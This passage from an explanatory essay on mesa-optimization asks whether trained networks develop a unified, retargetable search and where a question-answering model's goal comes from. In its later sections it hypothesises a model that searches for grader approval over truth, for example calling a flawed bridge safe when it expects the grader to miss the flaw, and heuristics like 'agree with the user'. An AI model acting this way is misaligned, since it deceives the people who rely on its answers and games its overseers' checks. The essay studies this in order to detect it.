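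The game networks offer some support to both sides. In Sokoban, the machinery that extends routes works for any target square, as Wentworth's account of heuristics would predict. But Leela's preference for safe play is tied to winning at chess and would be a poor guide for a player trying to lose. Heuristics seem to carry over to new goals of the same kind, but the argument for unified search requires either that they also carry over to very different kinds of goals or that new ones can be made quickly for those goals.

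Someone in the same discussion replied that narrowly specialised systems are not the most dangerous, because a system has to generalize to be dangerous in many situations. The commenter answered that general systems are also much better at some goals than others. People can in theory devote themselves to building large cubes of iron, but they are far better at seeking status. A retargeted system might therefore work towards its new goal and still lose out to systems whose goals nobody had changed. How much this matters depends on how fiercely such systems compete, which the participants disagreed about.

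### General heuristics and many searches

In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah summarised the interview with AI Impacts and described systems trained by reinforcement learning as a "grab bag of heuristics" that happen to correlate with high reward. Shah expects these heuristics to become more general as systems become more powerful, but doubts that the result will "decompose naturally into an objective function, a world model, and search".

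For example, a network might learn the rule "deal with the tightest constraint first" and apply it to travel, budgets and chess. This heuristic is very general, but it contains no separate record of a goal that an engineer could replace. Such a network could do well on the sharing test but fail the separation test.

In the exchange with Wentworth, Shah thought retargetable search would probably be absent from the systems that matter. Shah's earlier 70 per cent estimate for mesa-optimizers doesn't necessarily conflict with this view, because a network that learns as it runs need not have three parts that an engineer could separate.

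*Searching for Search*, a 2022 essay written at the AI company Conjecture, gives reasons to expect networks to develop separate parts. If every piece of a network depends on every other, almost any change during training will break something. In a modular network, training can improve one module without disturbing the rest. The essay also supports Wentworth's view that solving subproblems favors a search that accepts many goals, even in a system trained for only one.

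However, as the same essay notes, a transformer needs a separate copy of any subroutine that it uses at several stages of a pass, so it might end up with many searches. A network could have one search for chess tactics in its middle layers and another, unconnected search for arithmetic puzzles in later layers. Training could also produce a network that relies on heuristics for familiar questions and searches only when they fail. Leela's specialised attention heads and the piecemeal planning of language models are more consistent with these possibilities than with a single search.

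Failing to find a separate goal is weaker evidence than it may seem. In A\*, the goal is a location, and in a chess program's tree search it is a formula for scoring positions, but *Searching for Search* points out that nobody knows what form a goal would take in a network's learned search. The network might compare constraints instead of complete plans, as Wentworth's shopper does, so researchers who looked only for a list of candidate answers would miss its search.

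### Where a question-answering system would get its goal

Unified search doesn't require a lasting goal. A question-answering system receives a new goal with every question. If it had a unified search, the search could work towards one answer, stop, and then take up the next question without favoring either. Similarly, a satellite navigation program can plan a route to any town on the map without favoring a particular destination.

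If the model has a lasting goal, it could be in whatever part of the model turns a question into a target for the search. A model that developers reward for satisfying a grader might search for true answers, or it might always search for the answer the grader is most likely to accept. When the grader can check answers reliably, both aims lead to the same answers, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

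Searching for truth and searching for approval lead to different answers when the grader can't check them. If a model is asked whether a bridge is safe and the design has a flaw, a model that searches for truth would report the flaw, while one that searches for approval might say the bridge is safe if it predicted that the grader would miss the flaw. The second model's target changes with the wording of each question, but it always aims to satisfy the grader. In Wentworth's terms, that aim is the outermost call, and an engineer who changed only the target for one question would leave it in place.

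The argument's four premises are reasons to expect a search, but they don't show whether training would produce the model that searches for truth or the one that searches for approval. That depends on which aim fits the training answers and how easily the network can represent it.

A model also doesn't need search to favor answers that win approval. A bag of heuristics might include rules such as "agree with the user" and "sound confident", which make answers more pleasing and less accurate. These rules would tend to fail with an unfamiliar grader, whereas a model that searches could work out what that grader would accept. Search mainly affects how well a system pursues a bad aim in new situations.

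Hubinger and colleagues consider it unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. The examples here suggest that a system can have unified search without lasting goals, or lasting goals without unified search. The Sokoban network works towards the same kind of outcome in every puzzle, though its search is useless outside the game. A general problem-solver that took its goal entirely from each question would have a far more flexible search, but no goal of its own once it had answered.

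Researchers studying a real question-answering model would therefore need to examine how its search gets a target as well as how the search works. They could compare questions whose answers the grader can check with similar questions whose answers it can't. If the model's internal target matched the truth when the grader could check the answer and the grader's likely mistakes when it couldn't, the model would have a lasting aim that didn't come from any individual question.
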